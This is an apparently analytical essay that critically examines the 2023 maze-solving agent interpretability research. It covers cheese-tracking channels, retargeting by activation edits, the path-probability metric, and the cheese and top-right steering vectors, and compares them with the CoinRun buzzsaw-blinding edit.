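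The gap may also be small because the channels indicated different false locations. In the 30-maze test as the paper describes it, taken literally, a new pair of mazes is generated for each channel. In the random-location condition, the eleven channels could then indicate eleven different places, which might affect the agent's actions less than one consistent false location would. The March post describes a single alternative maze, so it isn't certain which version produced the numbers.

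Given these points, the result supports the team's hypothesis better than the averages suggest, but the hypothesis is still only approximately right. The eleven channels carry the cheese's location, the agent's actions depend on it, and at decision squares this accounts for most of the channels' effect. The channels also carry something else that affects the agent less, which the tests don't identify.

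### Do the negative activations matter?

Positive values in channel 55 mark the cheese. The negative values, which fill most of the channel, could also track it, but they show no obvious pattern, and the team suspected that they were "random garbage".

The negative values can't affect the convolutions inside the next residual block, because the block first sets them to zero. They can influence the agent's actions only through the addition at the end of that block, which carries them to the first convolution of the third IMPALA block.

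To test whether the negative values in channel 55 affect steering, the team replaced the whole channel with an artificial grid that had −0.2 everywhere except for one large positive value at a target. This steered the agent about as well as changing the target activation alone, so the precise pattern of negative values seems to matter little for steering. The main side effect seemed to be a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement also erased the positive values there. Because the grid kept the negative values at their usual level, the experiment can't show that the agent would behave the same without them.

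Mini and colleagues also cite the same-location replacements as evidence that the negative values are not important. Activations far from the cheese depend mostly on distant parts of the maze, so if the negative values were important, using those from another maze should have changed the agent's behaviour more than it did. This argument depends on same-location replacements having little effect, and given the 0.88% average and the 11% of changed choices, the negative values could still have some effect. A more direct test would be to set only the negative values to zero. The team mentions this among several interesting edits to channel 55, but the March post doesn't give the result.

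The conclusion may not apply to other agents. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze work, reports that in its agent, strongly negative activations mark the regions of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects objects. Looking only for positive values in that network would miss the main signal.

### Did the team find a circuit?

Mini and colleagues report finding circuits that correspond to the goal of reaching the cheese. In interpretability research, a circuit is usually a small part of a network that carries out a particular task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests proposed circuits in language models by how well they preserve the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to them, and whether they contain unnecessary parts.

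The eleven channels don't meet this standard, and the experiments weren't designed to show that they do. Testing whether the channels are sufficient for cheese-seeking would require keeping them and replacing everything outside the proposed circuit. The team instead changed the channels and kept the rest. The random-channel control suggests that most other channels don't track the cheese, but an average over random selections could easily hide a few that do. Moving the real cheese also steers the agent better than editing all eleven channels, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese.

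A circuit includes the steps that turn information into an action. Seven convolutions and a fully connected layer come after the eleven channels, and the team wrote in the March post that they didn't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels. The evidence supports that post's description of the channels as inputs to goal-oriented circuits better than it supports the October paper's claim to have identified the circuits themselves.

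The later layers respond differently to some of the eleven channels. Setting an activation in channel 88 has much the same effect as setting one in channel 55, but the effect of channel 42 seems confined to certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini also found signs of a difference between channels 55 and 42 using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each activation contributes to an output. In a comment under the post by Mini and colleagues, Grietzer suggested that channels such as 42 and 88 each start a computation that encourages the agent to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. This would fit the behavioural evidence that the cheese's attraction depends on its position, but nobody on the team had traced these computations.

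*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* describes movement-direction channels at the other end of the network. In the middle, the network must combine the cheese's location with the walls and the mouse's position to choose a direction.

The maze team found channels with a readable meaning and showed that changing them affects the agent, but did not explain the connections that lead from those channels to a move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives an idea of what explaining them would involve. It examines a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. Some of the network's channels store planned moves. A high activation at a location means that when a box is there, the player will push it in the direction assigned to that channel. The filters connecting these channels encode how each move changes a position, which helps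 explain how the network extends a plan from one square to the next. The paper calls even this a partial reverse-engineering.

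## How far can editing a few activations redirect the agent?

The 2023 team could often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by setting one activation out of 32,768, even when the real cheese was somewhere else. This worked best in the upper right and close to the agent's usual route there, and often failed elsewhere. Editing all eleven cheese-tracking channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit.

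### Setting one activation

Once the team had found channel 55, Turner had a hunch that moving its positive values would move the mouse. The team usually recorded predictions before an experiment, but he was too eager to see the result and didn't write one down. To send the mouse to a chosen square, the team did the following:

1. They took the square's position on the 25×25 maze grid and scaled it to the 16×16 grid of channel 55. A square four-fifths of the way across the maze grid corresponds to a cell four-fifths of the way across the channel.
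2. They ran the network on the current picture and paused at the layer that contains channel 55.
3. They set the activation in the chosen cell to +5.5 and left all the others alone.
4. They let the network finish, and the mouse made a move drawn from the resulting action probabilities.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 for every move.

A person can redirect the mouse during a run by changing the target between moves. The team's animations mark the target with a red dot, which is not part of the network's input.

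Each cell is wider than a maze square, so neighbouring squares often share a cell, and aiming at either requires the same edit. A 13×13 maze is about eight cells across, and a 3×3 maze is about two.

Cheese normally produces a value of about 0.6 in channel 55, so +5.5 is roughly nine times the usual signal. Mini and colleagues tried a range of strengths and picked this one by hand on seed 0. A strong signal may be necessary because the other ten cheese-tracking channels keep their original values, which indicate either the real cheese or no cheese. The experiment therefore shows that channel 55 can steer the agent when set far outside its normal range. It is weaker evidence of how much the channel matters in an ordinary run, where setting it to zero only slightly weakened the pursuit of cheese.

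In three of the October paper's main examples, the mouse ignores the real cheese and goes to the target. In a fourth, it fails to reach the target. Placing the same value in different cells sends the mouse to different places, so the successes aren't just the result of disrupting the network.

### Editing several channels

The team also tried two edits that spread the signal across more channels. One sets an activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven cheese-tracking channels. The other sets an activation to +2.3 in seven of them (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113), which the October paper calls the "effective" channels. The +1.0 edit is much closer to the values that real cheese produces. Mini and colleagues chose the strengths of the single-channel and eleven-channel edits to increase retargetability, so the results for those two edits are closer to the best they can do than to what untuned edits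 would achieve.

The mouse usually moves coherently even when one channel indicates a different cheese location from the other ten. This wasn't obvious in advance. In the March post, Mini and colleagues point out that the agent might have used the cheese's location to work out where the top right was. If so, it might have lost its ability to navigate when channel 55 indicated cheese on the left and channel 88 indicated cheese on the right.

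To show how the multi-channel edit performs on ordinary mazes, the team posted animations of the first three mazes they generated at random. In one of them, the agent was hard to redirect. The best kind of edit may also depend on the agent. Adding the same amount to every activation in a channel can completely redirect the key-collecting agent described in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*.

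### Normalized path probability

For the October paper, the team measured retargetability on the mazes from the first 100 seeds. They removed the cheese to reduce variance, aimed an edit at each open square in turn, and calculated a score called the normalized path probability:

P_path(s_t | π) = [π(a_0 | s_0) × π(a_1 | s_1) × … × π(a_(t−1) | s_(t−1))]^(1/t)

Here s_0 is the starting square, s_t is the target, and t is the number of steps on the shortest path between them. The term π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the policy, π, gives to the action that continues along this path from square s_i. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the mouse walks straight to the target without a single wasted move. Taking the t-th root turns this into a geometric mean, a kind of average probability per step. (When the target is the starting square, the score is the probability of doing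 nothing there.)

Taking the root keeps a distant square from getting a low score just because more steps lead to it. For example, a path on which every correct step has a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 whether it has five steps or fifty.

The team displayed the scores as heatmaps, which colour each square of the maze by the score for reaching it. In a heatmap of the unedited agent, the squares near the route from the bottom-left to the top-right corner score highest. In a heatmap of retargeting, each square's score comes from a separate edit aimed at that square. A strongly coloured area therefore shows where different edits can send the agent, rather than a route that any one edited agent would follow.

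On 13×13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for the edit to all eleven channels. Mini and colleagues report results for the unedited agent and for moving the cheese only as heatmaps, without averages. This is a serious gap, because the unedited agent already scores high for squares on its usual route. Without its average, we can't tell how much of the 0.647 is due to the edit.

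The averages probably also come from few mazes. Mazes come in twelve sizes, so only about eight of the first 100 would be 13×13. Seed 0, the maze on which the team tuned the +5.5 edit, appears to be one of them.

### What the score leaves out

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the path to the target, not the share of attempts in which the mouse reaches it. If a target is ten steps away and its score equals the average, the mouse's chance of walking there without an error is 0.647^10, or about 1.3%, with the edit to channel 55. Editing all eleven channels raises the average score by 0.048, to 0.695, which doubles that chance to a still small 2.6% or so.

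The mouse can still arrive after making mistakes. It might bump into a wall, do nothing for a turn, or step back and then continue. The score counts all of these against the edit, although some of them hardly matter. Two made-up agents on a ten-step path show how misleading this can be:

| | Probability of the correct action | Score | Chance of a perfect walk | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
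| Slow agent | 0.65 at every step, otherwise does nothing | 0.65 | 1.3% | It reaches the target in about 15 moves |
| Misdirected agent | 0.95 at nine steps and 0.05 at a fork, where it otherwise takes the other branch | 0.71 | 3.2% | It goes somewhere else |

The misdirected agent has the higher score, even though the edit failed at the only place where the agent had to choose. On a longer path, that failure would lower the score even less. If the path had thirty steps, and the agent had a 0.05 chance of taking the correct branch at the fork and a 0.95 chance of acting correctly at every other step, the score would be 0.86. The two agents would differ clearly in their probability of taking the correct action at the fork, which is the measure the team used to study the choice between cheese and corner.

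Averaging over a whole maze also hides how much scores vary between target squares. Some targets lie on the way to the top-right corner, where the agent would probably go anyway, and others lie at the ends of long side branches. An average of 0.65 could come from moderate success everywhere, or from near-perfect scores on easy squares and very poor ones on the rest. The heatmaps show that scores on easy and hard squares do differ a great deal.

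Removing the cheese also makes the task different from the one in the animations, where the edit has to draw the mouse away from real cheese as well as towards the target. The averages don't measure whether the edit can do that. They also don't measure whether the mouse would stay at the target, because a mouse that passes through the target square on its way to the corner gets full credit.

### Where retargeting fails

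The best predictor of whether an edit will work is the target's distance from the path between the start and the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured this distance in steps through the maze and plotted the average score at each distance for the edit to the seven "effective" channels. The score was about 0.9 for targets on the path, fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away, and levelled off at around 0.2 for the most distant ones. Only large mazes have squares that far from the path, so the averages at long distances come from less data and vary more.

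An agent that chose uniformly at random among its five actions would score 0.2, so on this measure the edited agent does no better than chance on the most distant targets. The example of the misdirected agent shows that one wrong turn on a long path couldn't produce such a low score. The network must be giving the correct action a low probability at many steps, as it would if the mouse kept trying to turn back towards the top right.

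The animations and examples follow the same pattern. On seed 0, the edit to channel 55 works reliably in the top half of the maze and less well in the bottom half. When the team tried the same few target cells on other 13×13 mazes, the mouse often went to the top right instead of to targets far from the path. In some mazes, the edit didn't change the mouse's most probable route at all.

This is roughly what one would expect, because the agent often ignores real cheese that is far from the top-right corner, so an edit that imitates cheese in such a place should often fail too. In both cases, the direction channels that *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* describes near the end of the network may be pointing to the top right.

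A reader of the March post asked how often the team could send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner of the largest mazes while the cheese stayed in the top right. Turner guessed 50% for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, with about 11 activations edited. He based this on having watched many runs and hadn't calculated the statistics. He thought also using the cheese vector might raise the success rates.

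If there really is a large gap between the two corners, it would have to come from the network, because the mouse starts in the bottom left and the program that generates the mazes treats them the same. The gap would also fit the better results in the top half of seed 0, but the October paper doesn't report separate scores for each corner.

The effect of maze size is harder to interpret. In the March post, Mini and colleagues thought the agent seemed more retargetable in one larger maze. But in their later measurements, which covered far more mazes, average scores fell as mazes got larger. This doesn't show that the edits themselves become weaker in large mazes.

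A 3×3 maze has only seven open squares, arranged in a single corridor. An agent that merely avoids bumping into walls will score well on many of these squares as targets, with or without an edit. A 25×25 maze has 337 open squares, many of them on long side branches, so its average includes many more difficult targets. To test whether size itself matters, one would have to compare targets at the same distance from the top-right path in mazes of different sizes, and subtract the unedited agent's score.

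### Comparing the edited agent with the unedited one

For distance, though not for maze size, Mini and colleagues did make a comparison with the unedited agent. They divided the score for reaching a square with the edit by the score for reaching the same square without it:

ratio = P_path(s_t | π_retarget) / P_path(s_t | π)

A ratio above 1 means the edit made the direct path to the target more probable. Suppose an edit raises the agent's score for a square on its usual route from 0.90 to 0.92. The ratio is only 1.02, because the agent was already going that way. If an edit raises the score for a square on a side branch from 0.10 to 0.30, the ratio is 3. That edit has changed the agent's tendencies much more, even though the final score is lower.

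The average ratio peaked at about 5 for targets near the top-right path, then declined with distance but stayed above 1. This is the best evidence that the edits themselves have an effect, since the agent's existing tendency to go to the top right can't explain an improvement over the unedited agent. It also shows that the effect extends to distant parts of the maze, where the edits seem to do almost nothing if you look only at the scores.

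Mini and colleagues conclude that retargeting makes the agent more likely to reach a square at any distance from the top-right path. This is true on average, but an average ratio above 1 can include squares where the edit made no difference or made the agent less likely to reach them. A few squares that the unedited agent almost never approaches can also raise the average a lot, because their ratios have very small denominators.

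A high ratio also doesn't mean that the mouse will reach the target. In the side-branch example, if the target is ten steps away, the edit makes a perfect walk about 59,000 times more likely, but the chance is still only about 1 in 170,000.

### Why moving the real cheese works better

For their last comparison, the team placed real cheese on each square in turn, ran the unmodified network, and calculated the score for reaching that square. The resulting heatmap showed higher scores than editing channel 55 or all eleven channels did.

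Mini and colleagues reason that if the network tracked the cheese only through the eleven channels, editing them would probably work as well as moving the cheese. Editing them works less well, so they infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they haven't identified. They only suggest this in the text but state it more firmly in the heatmap caption.

The conclusion is plausible, but the edits only crudely imitate what cheese does to the eleven channels. Real cheese produces a patch of positive values that can cover several cells, with a different pattern in each channel. The edit changes one cell per channel and gives every channel the same value. The edited cell may also be slightly off target, because the cells don't line up with the maze squares. These differences could explain some of the shortfall, even if the team had found every channel that matters.

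Everything the later layers receive passes through the 128 channels at this point, so real cheese can influence the agent only through them. Its additional effect must come from the other 117 channels, from parts of the eleven channels that the edit doesn't reproduce, or from both.

A more precise experiment could separate these possibilities by running the network twice on the same maze with the mouse in the same place, once without cheese and once with cheese at the target. The experimenter would then copy all the activations in the eleven channels from the second run into the first, leaving the other 117 channels unchanged. If the agent went to the target as reliably as it goes to real cheese, the eleven channels would be enough and the original edits would have been poor copies. If it still fell short, the rest of the effect would have to come from the other 117 channels.

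## What does subtracting the cheese vector do?

Subtracting the cheese vector usually makes the agent pass by the cheese and head for the top right. The edit can change all 128 channels at once, so it also affects cheese information outside the eleven cheese-tracking channels. It seems to work mainly by removing the traces of cheese at one place in the image, so the agent acts much as it would if no cheese were there. The 2023 team tried this edit first, at Turner's suggestion.

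### Computing the vector

The cheese vector, the activations with cheese minus those without, comes from two forward passes with the mouse on its starting square:

V = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

Here A stands for all 32,768 activations at the layer that contains channel 55. The team then adds a multiple of V to the activations at every later step, wherever the mouse is:

A′(cheese, x) = A(cheese, x) + α × V

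Here x is the mouse's current square, and α sets the direction and strength of the edit. An α of −1 subtracts the vector, and an α of +1 adds it. Mini and colleagues tried other strengths but found they made no appreciable difference.

The March post illustrates this with an imaginary layer with two activations. They are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so V is (1, 1). When the mouse walks to the top-right corner, the activations with cheese become (0, 0). Subtracting V gives (−1, −1), and the rest of the network runs on those values.

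### Is this just deleting the cheese?

On the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector V has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. If the activations with cheese are (1, 3) and V is (1, 1), subtracting V gives (0, 2), which is what the network computes without cheese. Mini and colleagues say the terms no longer cancel once the mouse has moved, because V still comes from the starting square.

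To see what is left over, let D(x) be the difference that the cheese makes to the activations when the mouse is on square x. V is then D(start), and subtracting it gives:

A′(cheese, x) = A(no cheese, x) + [D(x) − D(start)]

Subtracting the vector gives the same activations as deleting the cheese when the bracket is zero, which means that the cheese changes the activations by the same amount at both squares. In the two-number example, this would happen if the activations at the corner without cheese were (−1, −1). If they were (−3, 0), the result would differ from them by (2, −1).

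The answer to the objection is correct, but the network's design limits how much it matters. The mouse and the cheese can each affect at most a 10×10 patch of each channel, so the mouse's position can change D only where the two patches overlap. The patches can't overlap if the mouse and the cheese are about 16 maze squares apart, horizontally or vertically. When both the starting square and the current square are that far from the cheese, the bracket is exactly zero and the edit is the same as deletion.

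This can happen only in the larger mazes. In a 13×13 maze, the patches can overlap wherever the mouse stands, though their effects may be faint near the edges. So the edit least resembles a plain deletion when the mouse is close to the cheese.

A reader of the March post made a related argument that subtracting the difference between the images with and without cheese from the input pixels would remove the cheese from the picture. The reader expected a similar effect at later layers while the network was still mostly decoding the image. The layer where the subtraction stopped working would then be where the agent had begun to plan its moves.

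That would be a neat way to find where planning begins, but Turner's memory of his own trials doesn't quite fit. He recalled subtracting the vector at each available layer and getting good results only at this one, though he hadn't checked recently. Failure at later layers would fit the reader's account, but failure at earlier ones is puzzling, because objects affect smaller patches there and the subtraction should be even closer to deletion. Perhaps the results at those layers were just less interesting to look at. Measuring the effect at each layer would show whether the subtraction really fails there.

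### The test on 100 mazes

The team measured how likely the agent was to move from the decision square towards the cheese on seeds 0 to 99. Subtracting the vector cut the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving towards the top-right corner rose substantially, while the probability of doing anything else, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed, so the agent could still get around the maze.

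The effect was also consistent. Mini and colleagues found only one maze, seed 16, where the subtraction noticeably raised the probability of moving towards the cheese, and the increase was just 0.005. Setting channel 55 to zero had only slightly weakened the pursuit of cheese, so removing the cheese's traces from every channel is far more effective than zeroing one.

With a median of 0.03, half the mazes still have a higher value, and the March post describes the agent as ignoring the cheese "most of the time". The comparison also lacks a baseline, because the team didn't report how much probability the agent gives the same move in a maze without cheese. If that median were also about 0.03, the edit would be hiding the cheese almost perfectly, but if it were 0.10, the edit would be making the agent avoid the cheese's location, which would need a different explanation.

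### The control with random numbers

The team worried that subtracting the cheese vector stopped the agent from finding the cheese only because any large disturbance might. To check, they generated random numbers similar in size to the vector's entries and added those to the activations instead. This made the policy somewhat incoherent. In the vector field they show, the arrows shrink and scatter, whereas subtracting the cheese vector leaves a clear path to the top right.

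This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. It is weaker evidence that the cheese vector's pattern matters, because the cheese can change only part of each channel. Random numbers spread over the whole layer would also disturb what the network has computed about distant walls, which alone could ruin its navigation. A closer control would shuffle the cheese vector's own values within the patch that the cheese affects. The team also tried something similar, applying a cheese vector from one maze in a different maze.

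### Grietzer's hypothesis

The team first guessed that the vector carried a general motivation to seek cheese, and that subtracting it would weaken that motivation. If so, adding the vector should have made the agent seek cheese more, but it had almost no effect.

Grietzer proposed that the vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese at one place. Subtracting it would remove the signs of cheese there. Adding it would strengthen them, which would make little difference if the network had already detected the cheese. This hypothesis makes several predictions that would not follow if the vector affected a general motivation for cheese.

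**Transfer between mazes.** If the vector hides cheese at one place, it should work in any maze with cheese at that place, whatever the walls are like. Seeds 0 and 795 have different layouts and wall colours, but their cheese is in the same position in the image. The vector from seed 0 also made the agent ignore the cheese in seed 795. This is a fairly easy test, because the unedited agent was only weakly attracted to the cheese in seed 795.

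A vector from one maze often transferred to a second maze when the cheese there was within two squares of its original position, both horizontally and vertically. This fits the channels' coarse grid, where two maze squares span only about one and a third cells, so the traces of cheese in the two mazes still largely overlap. The two-square limit comes from looking at examples, and Mini and colleagues don't report a success rate for each distance.

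The team found that the vector from seed 0 had no effect in seed 3, and they report that a vector from one maze usually fails in another. If the vector represented a general motivation to reach cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was. The failure also removes much of the worry that the vector only disturbs the network at random, since the same vector redirects the agent in seed 0 but not in seed 3.

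Activations in channel 55 suggest why a misplaced cheese vector does so little harm. Cheese raises an activation there from about −0.2 to about 0.6, so the vector's value is about 0.8. Subtracting it where there is no cheese gives about −1.0. The next residual block sets negative values to zero before its convolutions, so −1.0 and −0.2 have the same effect on them. This is probably only part of the reason, since negative values can also bypass the convolutions and other channels may behave differently.

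If subtracting the cheese vector only hid the cheese, the edited agent in a maze with cheese should behave exactly like the unedited agent in the same maze without it. The two vector fields are almost identical in seeds 0 and 12 but differ in seed 7, and the October paper mentions a few mazes where they differ. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does but "not the whole story".

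The leftover bracket offers a simple explanation for the exceptions. Seed 7 is a U-shaped maze, apparently one of the smallest, so the mouse can never get far from the cheese. The traces of the mouse and the cheese overlap everywhere, and the correction that is right on the starting square may be wrong a step or two later. Subtracting the vector in seed 7 might therefore differ from deleting the cheese only because it hides the cheese imperfectly. If so, mismatches should be more common in small mazes and on squares near the cheese, which the team could check by comparing subtraction with deletion over the same 100 seeds.

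The sources differ slightly on how far the hypothesis holds. The March post warns that the subtraction does not make the agent act as if it couldn't see the cheese. An appendix heading in the October paper says that the subtraction "probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location". The examples support the October wording if "removes" is read as "nearly removes".

### Why adding the vector does nothing

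Adding the vector roughly doubles the cheese's effect on the activations, but it barely changed the probability of moving towards the cheese across the 100 mazes. Grietzer's explanation is that once the network has detected the cheese, the vector can't make it any more visible.

The probability may have been too high to rise further in many mazes, since its original median was 0.81. But it had plenty of room to rise in mazes like those where the agent missed the cheese, which made up more than a quarter of the mazes in the behavioural statistics. So a faint signal doesn't seem to be what keeps the agent from going to distant cheese.

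Where there is cheese, adding the vector raises channel 55 from about 0.6 to about 1.4, and the next block does not cut off positive values. The limit must therefore come from a later part of the network that responds similarly to 0.6 and 1.4. The team did not identify that part.

The strong edits to channel 55 in the retargeting experiments fit the idea that extra signal matters only when the evidence for cheese is incomplete. There was no cheese at the target in those experiments, so the other channels carried no sign of any.

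Turner reports that in seed 0, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in a related network, which was trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 squares. Subtracting it worked much as it did in the main network. So the limit on addition isn't inherent to networks trained on this task.

The hypothesis also predicts that adding the vector in a maze with no cheese will draw the mouse to the place where the cheese was when the team computed the vector. This has to work on the starting square, because adding the vector to the activations without cheese gives exactly the activations with cheese. Checking whether it still works as the mouse approaches the empty square would be a good test, and a fairer one than adding the vector to a maze that already has cheese.

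(Subtracting the cheese vector can also be combined with adding the top-right vector, and Turner found that the agent then shows both effects.)

### An earlier way to blind an agent

Three years before the maze project, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, made an agent partly blind to chosen objects. The agent played an earlier version of CoinRun, where it had to dodge enemies and stationary buzzsaws to reach a coin. Its network had five convolutional layers and no memory. The researchers worked at the third layer, where interpretable features were easiest to find.

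They took a few thousand images from the game and estimated how much each activation at this layer contributed to the critic's prediction of success in each image. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, which summarizes many channels as a few recurring combinations. Each combination is a direction, v, with one number per channel, and one of these directions corresponded to buzzsaws.

To blind the agent, they removed that direction from the activations, a, at every position in the image:

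a′ = a − (a·v / ‖v‖²) v

The fraction measures how much of v is present in a. For example, with two channels and v = (1, 0), activations of (3, 2) become (0, 2), while activations of (0, 2) don't change. Hilton and colleagues built this step into the weights of the next layer, so the change was permanent. Each direction lay mostly in one channel, so the edit nearly disconnected that channel from the next layer.

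They tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent collided with whenever it failed. The table gives the percentage of levels failed for each cause.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
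| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were precise. Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it hit them about 34 times as often, while the rate of its other failures stayed roughly the same. The second edit also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, but enemies can change direction, so an agent that fails to notice one moving left may well hit it after it turns around.

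The last row shows how fully the edit blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, and the edit raised it by about 12, or 39% as much. Repeating the edit raised this share to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. Hilton and colleagues inferred that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and the maze team later drew a similar conclusion about cheese. The cheese vector has no comparable figure because the maze team compared its effect with cheese-free mazes only by eye.

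In the March post, Mini and colleagues overstate the contrast between their edits, which they say were designed by hand, and the CoinRun edits, which they say relied on optimization. An algorithm did search for the directions used in CoinRun, but nobody optimized the edit itself to make the agent hit buzzsaws, and Hilton and colleagues also describe their model as hand-edited. The cheese vector is easier to find, though, since it takes two forward passes instead of thousands of pictures.

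The two edits differ more in how they change the activations. The CoinRun edit removes any buzzsaw direction present in the activations, anywhere in the image, and changes nothing where there is none. Subtracting the cheese vector removes a fixed pattern at a fixed place, whether or not there is cheese there. This is adequate in a maze, where the cheese doesn't move. In CoinRun the view follows the agent, so a buzzsaw shifts across the image as the agent runs, and a vector computed from one image would soon change the activations in the wrong place.

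Early in the project, Turner recorded a 70% chance that simply adding or subtracting activations would work at least as well as the buzzsaw edit. On 4 March 2023 he lowered it to 40% because he realized that buzzsaws move in the agent's field of view. Five days later, after further results that the March post didn't include, he raised it to 60%.

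## What does adding the top-right vector do?

Adding the top-right vector often draws the agent to the top-right corner, including in some mazes where it would normally stop at a dead end. The vector is the activations for a maze with an extra corridor to the extreme top right, minus the activations for the same maze without it. Most of the results make sense if the vector encodes the corridor at a particular place in the image, but the team reported no direct test of this.

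### Two mazes and a corridor

Turner explains in *Maze-solving agents* (2023) that he looked for this vector because a teammate had challenged him. The teammate argued that if adding and subtracting activations was as powerful as Turner believed, the maze network should have more than one useful vector. Turner had failed to find a second one in January, and Lisa Thiergart, who helped organise the project, had already searched for a top-right vector. Turner decided he would be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find one within a day. After five minutes' thought he had an idea, which he gave a 30% chance of working, and it worked.

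The idea came from Grietzer's observation that the agent is more drawn to the top right when the farthest square it can reach in that direction is closer to the grid's top-right corner. A maze's top-right square is always open, but a maze smaller than 25×25 is surrounded by solid wall, so its corner doesn't reach the grid's corner. Turner therefore added a corridor from the maze to the grid's corner, because opening a single isolated square there doesn't work.

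He ran the network on both versions of the maze, with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese in the same place, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

T = A(corridor, start) − A(no corridor, start)

He then added a multiple of T at every step in the original maze, at the same layer as the cheese vector:

A′(x) = A(x) + α × T

The formula in the October paper's main text is almost certainly a mistake. It subtracts the altered maze's activations from the original's and removes the cheese from the altered maze, which contradicts both the paper's appendix and Turner's post. Adding a vector computed that way would amount to subtracting the top-right vector and adding the cheese vector, and neither has much effect.

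When the mouse is on the starting square, adding T with α = 1 gives exactly the activations that the network would compute if the corridor were in the maze. As with the cheese vector, this stays true after the mouse moves, as long as the mouse is too far from the corridor for their effects on the activations to overlap. In a 13×13 maze such as seed 0, these effects can overlap from the start, and the overlap grows as the mouse approaches the top right. The edit is therefore least like a real corridor near the corner, where the agent has to make its last few turns.

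One could measure how much this matters by comparing the edited and unedited agents in the maze with the corridor, much as the team did for the cheese vector.

### Results in 100 mazes and in four examples

Mini and colleagues measured the probability that the agent's first move from the decision square would be towards the top-right corner in 100 mazes. Adding the vector raised this probability, but subtracting the vector did not lower it. They call the effect of adding it strong, but they show it only in a plot and don't state an average.

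The vector probably had no effect in some of the 100 mazes. A 25×25 maze already reaches the corner of the grid, so there is no higher square to open and its vector should be zero. About eight of the 100 would be that large.

The decision-square measure also doesn't capture one of the vector's most visible effects, which is to make the agent more likely to reach the top-right corner. In seed 0, the unedited agent heads to the right-hand side of the maze but settles in a dead end below the corner. Adding the vector with α = 1 sends it to the corner, and most of the arrows that change are in the upper right quarter of the maze. The vector has a similar effect in seed 22. In seed 2, it makes the agent much more likely to go to the corner.

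The vector changes nothing in seed 1. Turner found that small mazes were usually less affected, and he didn't know why. There may be little to change in seed 1 because it is a 3×3 maze with no side branches.

### Raising the coefficient

Turner also varied α in seed 0:

| Coefficient | Effect in seed 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor changes |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | The agent goes up instead of down in the right-most column |
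| 10 | Little change in most of the maze, but the agent is more likely to go up in the right-most column |
| 20 | The agent becomes much more likely to go down or left on every square |

He concluded that adding half the vector increases the attraction a little and adding one or two times the vector increases it more. The results in seed 0 support this for coefficients between 0.5 and 1, but they don't show the attraction growing further above 1. Mini and colleagues also found that optimizing the coefficient made no appreciable difference. So the coefficient seems to offer only limited control over how strongly the corner attracts the agent.

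At 20, the agent consistently favours moves that lead away from the corner, so the action probabilities aren't random, although Turner describes them as having crumbled "into garbage". An overloaded network might default to one or two actions, or the later layers might respond to a very strong corridor signal in the opposite way from a moderate one. Repeating the test in mazes with different layouts, and with random vectors of the same size, would help distinguish these explanations.

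### What the vector does in other mazes

Mini and colleagues report that a top-right vector from one maze often works in another. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the top-right corner, and that the vector increases this priority. If so, the vector should encode something like a goal and send the agent to the corner of whatever maze it is in. But the vector could instead encode a direction, such as up and right, or a fixed location in the image. Turner's three examples of transfer support different interpretations.

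The vector from seed 0 works well in seed 2, where the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. All three explanations can account for this. A fixed location would work if the corridor from seed 0 began close enough to the corner of seed 2.

In seed 28, the vector from seed 0 doesn't quite take the agent to the corner. Turner describes its influence as "go up and then right", which sounds most like a direction. If the vector gave the agent a goal of reaching the corner, the agent should have got there, at least if the vector was strong enough. The vector could still mark a fixed location, since that location might not be the corner in seed 28.

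The most revealing case is the vector from seed 1, the 3×3 maze, which Turner added in the larger maze of seed 60. The agent navigated competently to the middle of the maze. Neither a goal of reaching the top-right corner nor a general tendency to go up and right would make it stop there. The vector might instead attract the agent to a fixed location in the image, because Procgen places small mazes in the middle of the image, so the corridor added to seed 1 starts near the middle too. This explanation is incomplete because the corridor continues to the extreme corner and the agent doesn't. Perhaps the walls of seed 60 prevent the agent from following the rest of the corridor's trace.

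The network's design also supports the fixed-location explanation. At the edited layer, the corridor can change only the activations near it, so the top-right vector is exactly zero in cells far from the corridor. The later layers could still turn these local changes into a general push up and right, perhaps through the direction channels near the end of the network.

A simple experiment would be to shift the vector a few cells across the 16×16 grid before adding it. If the vector marks a location, the agent's destination should move with it. If it raises the priority of the corner or gives a direction, the destination should stay about the same.

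### Adding one vector and subtracting the other

Turner found that subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the corner. He called the effects of the two vectors "roughly additive", and Mini and colleagues were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere with each other. The post and the October paper each show a single example of the combination, and neither gives a success rate over many mazes. In the paper's appendix, Mini and colleagues claim only that the vectors "sometimes" don't interfere.

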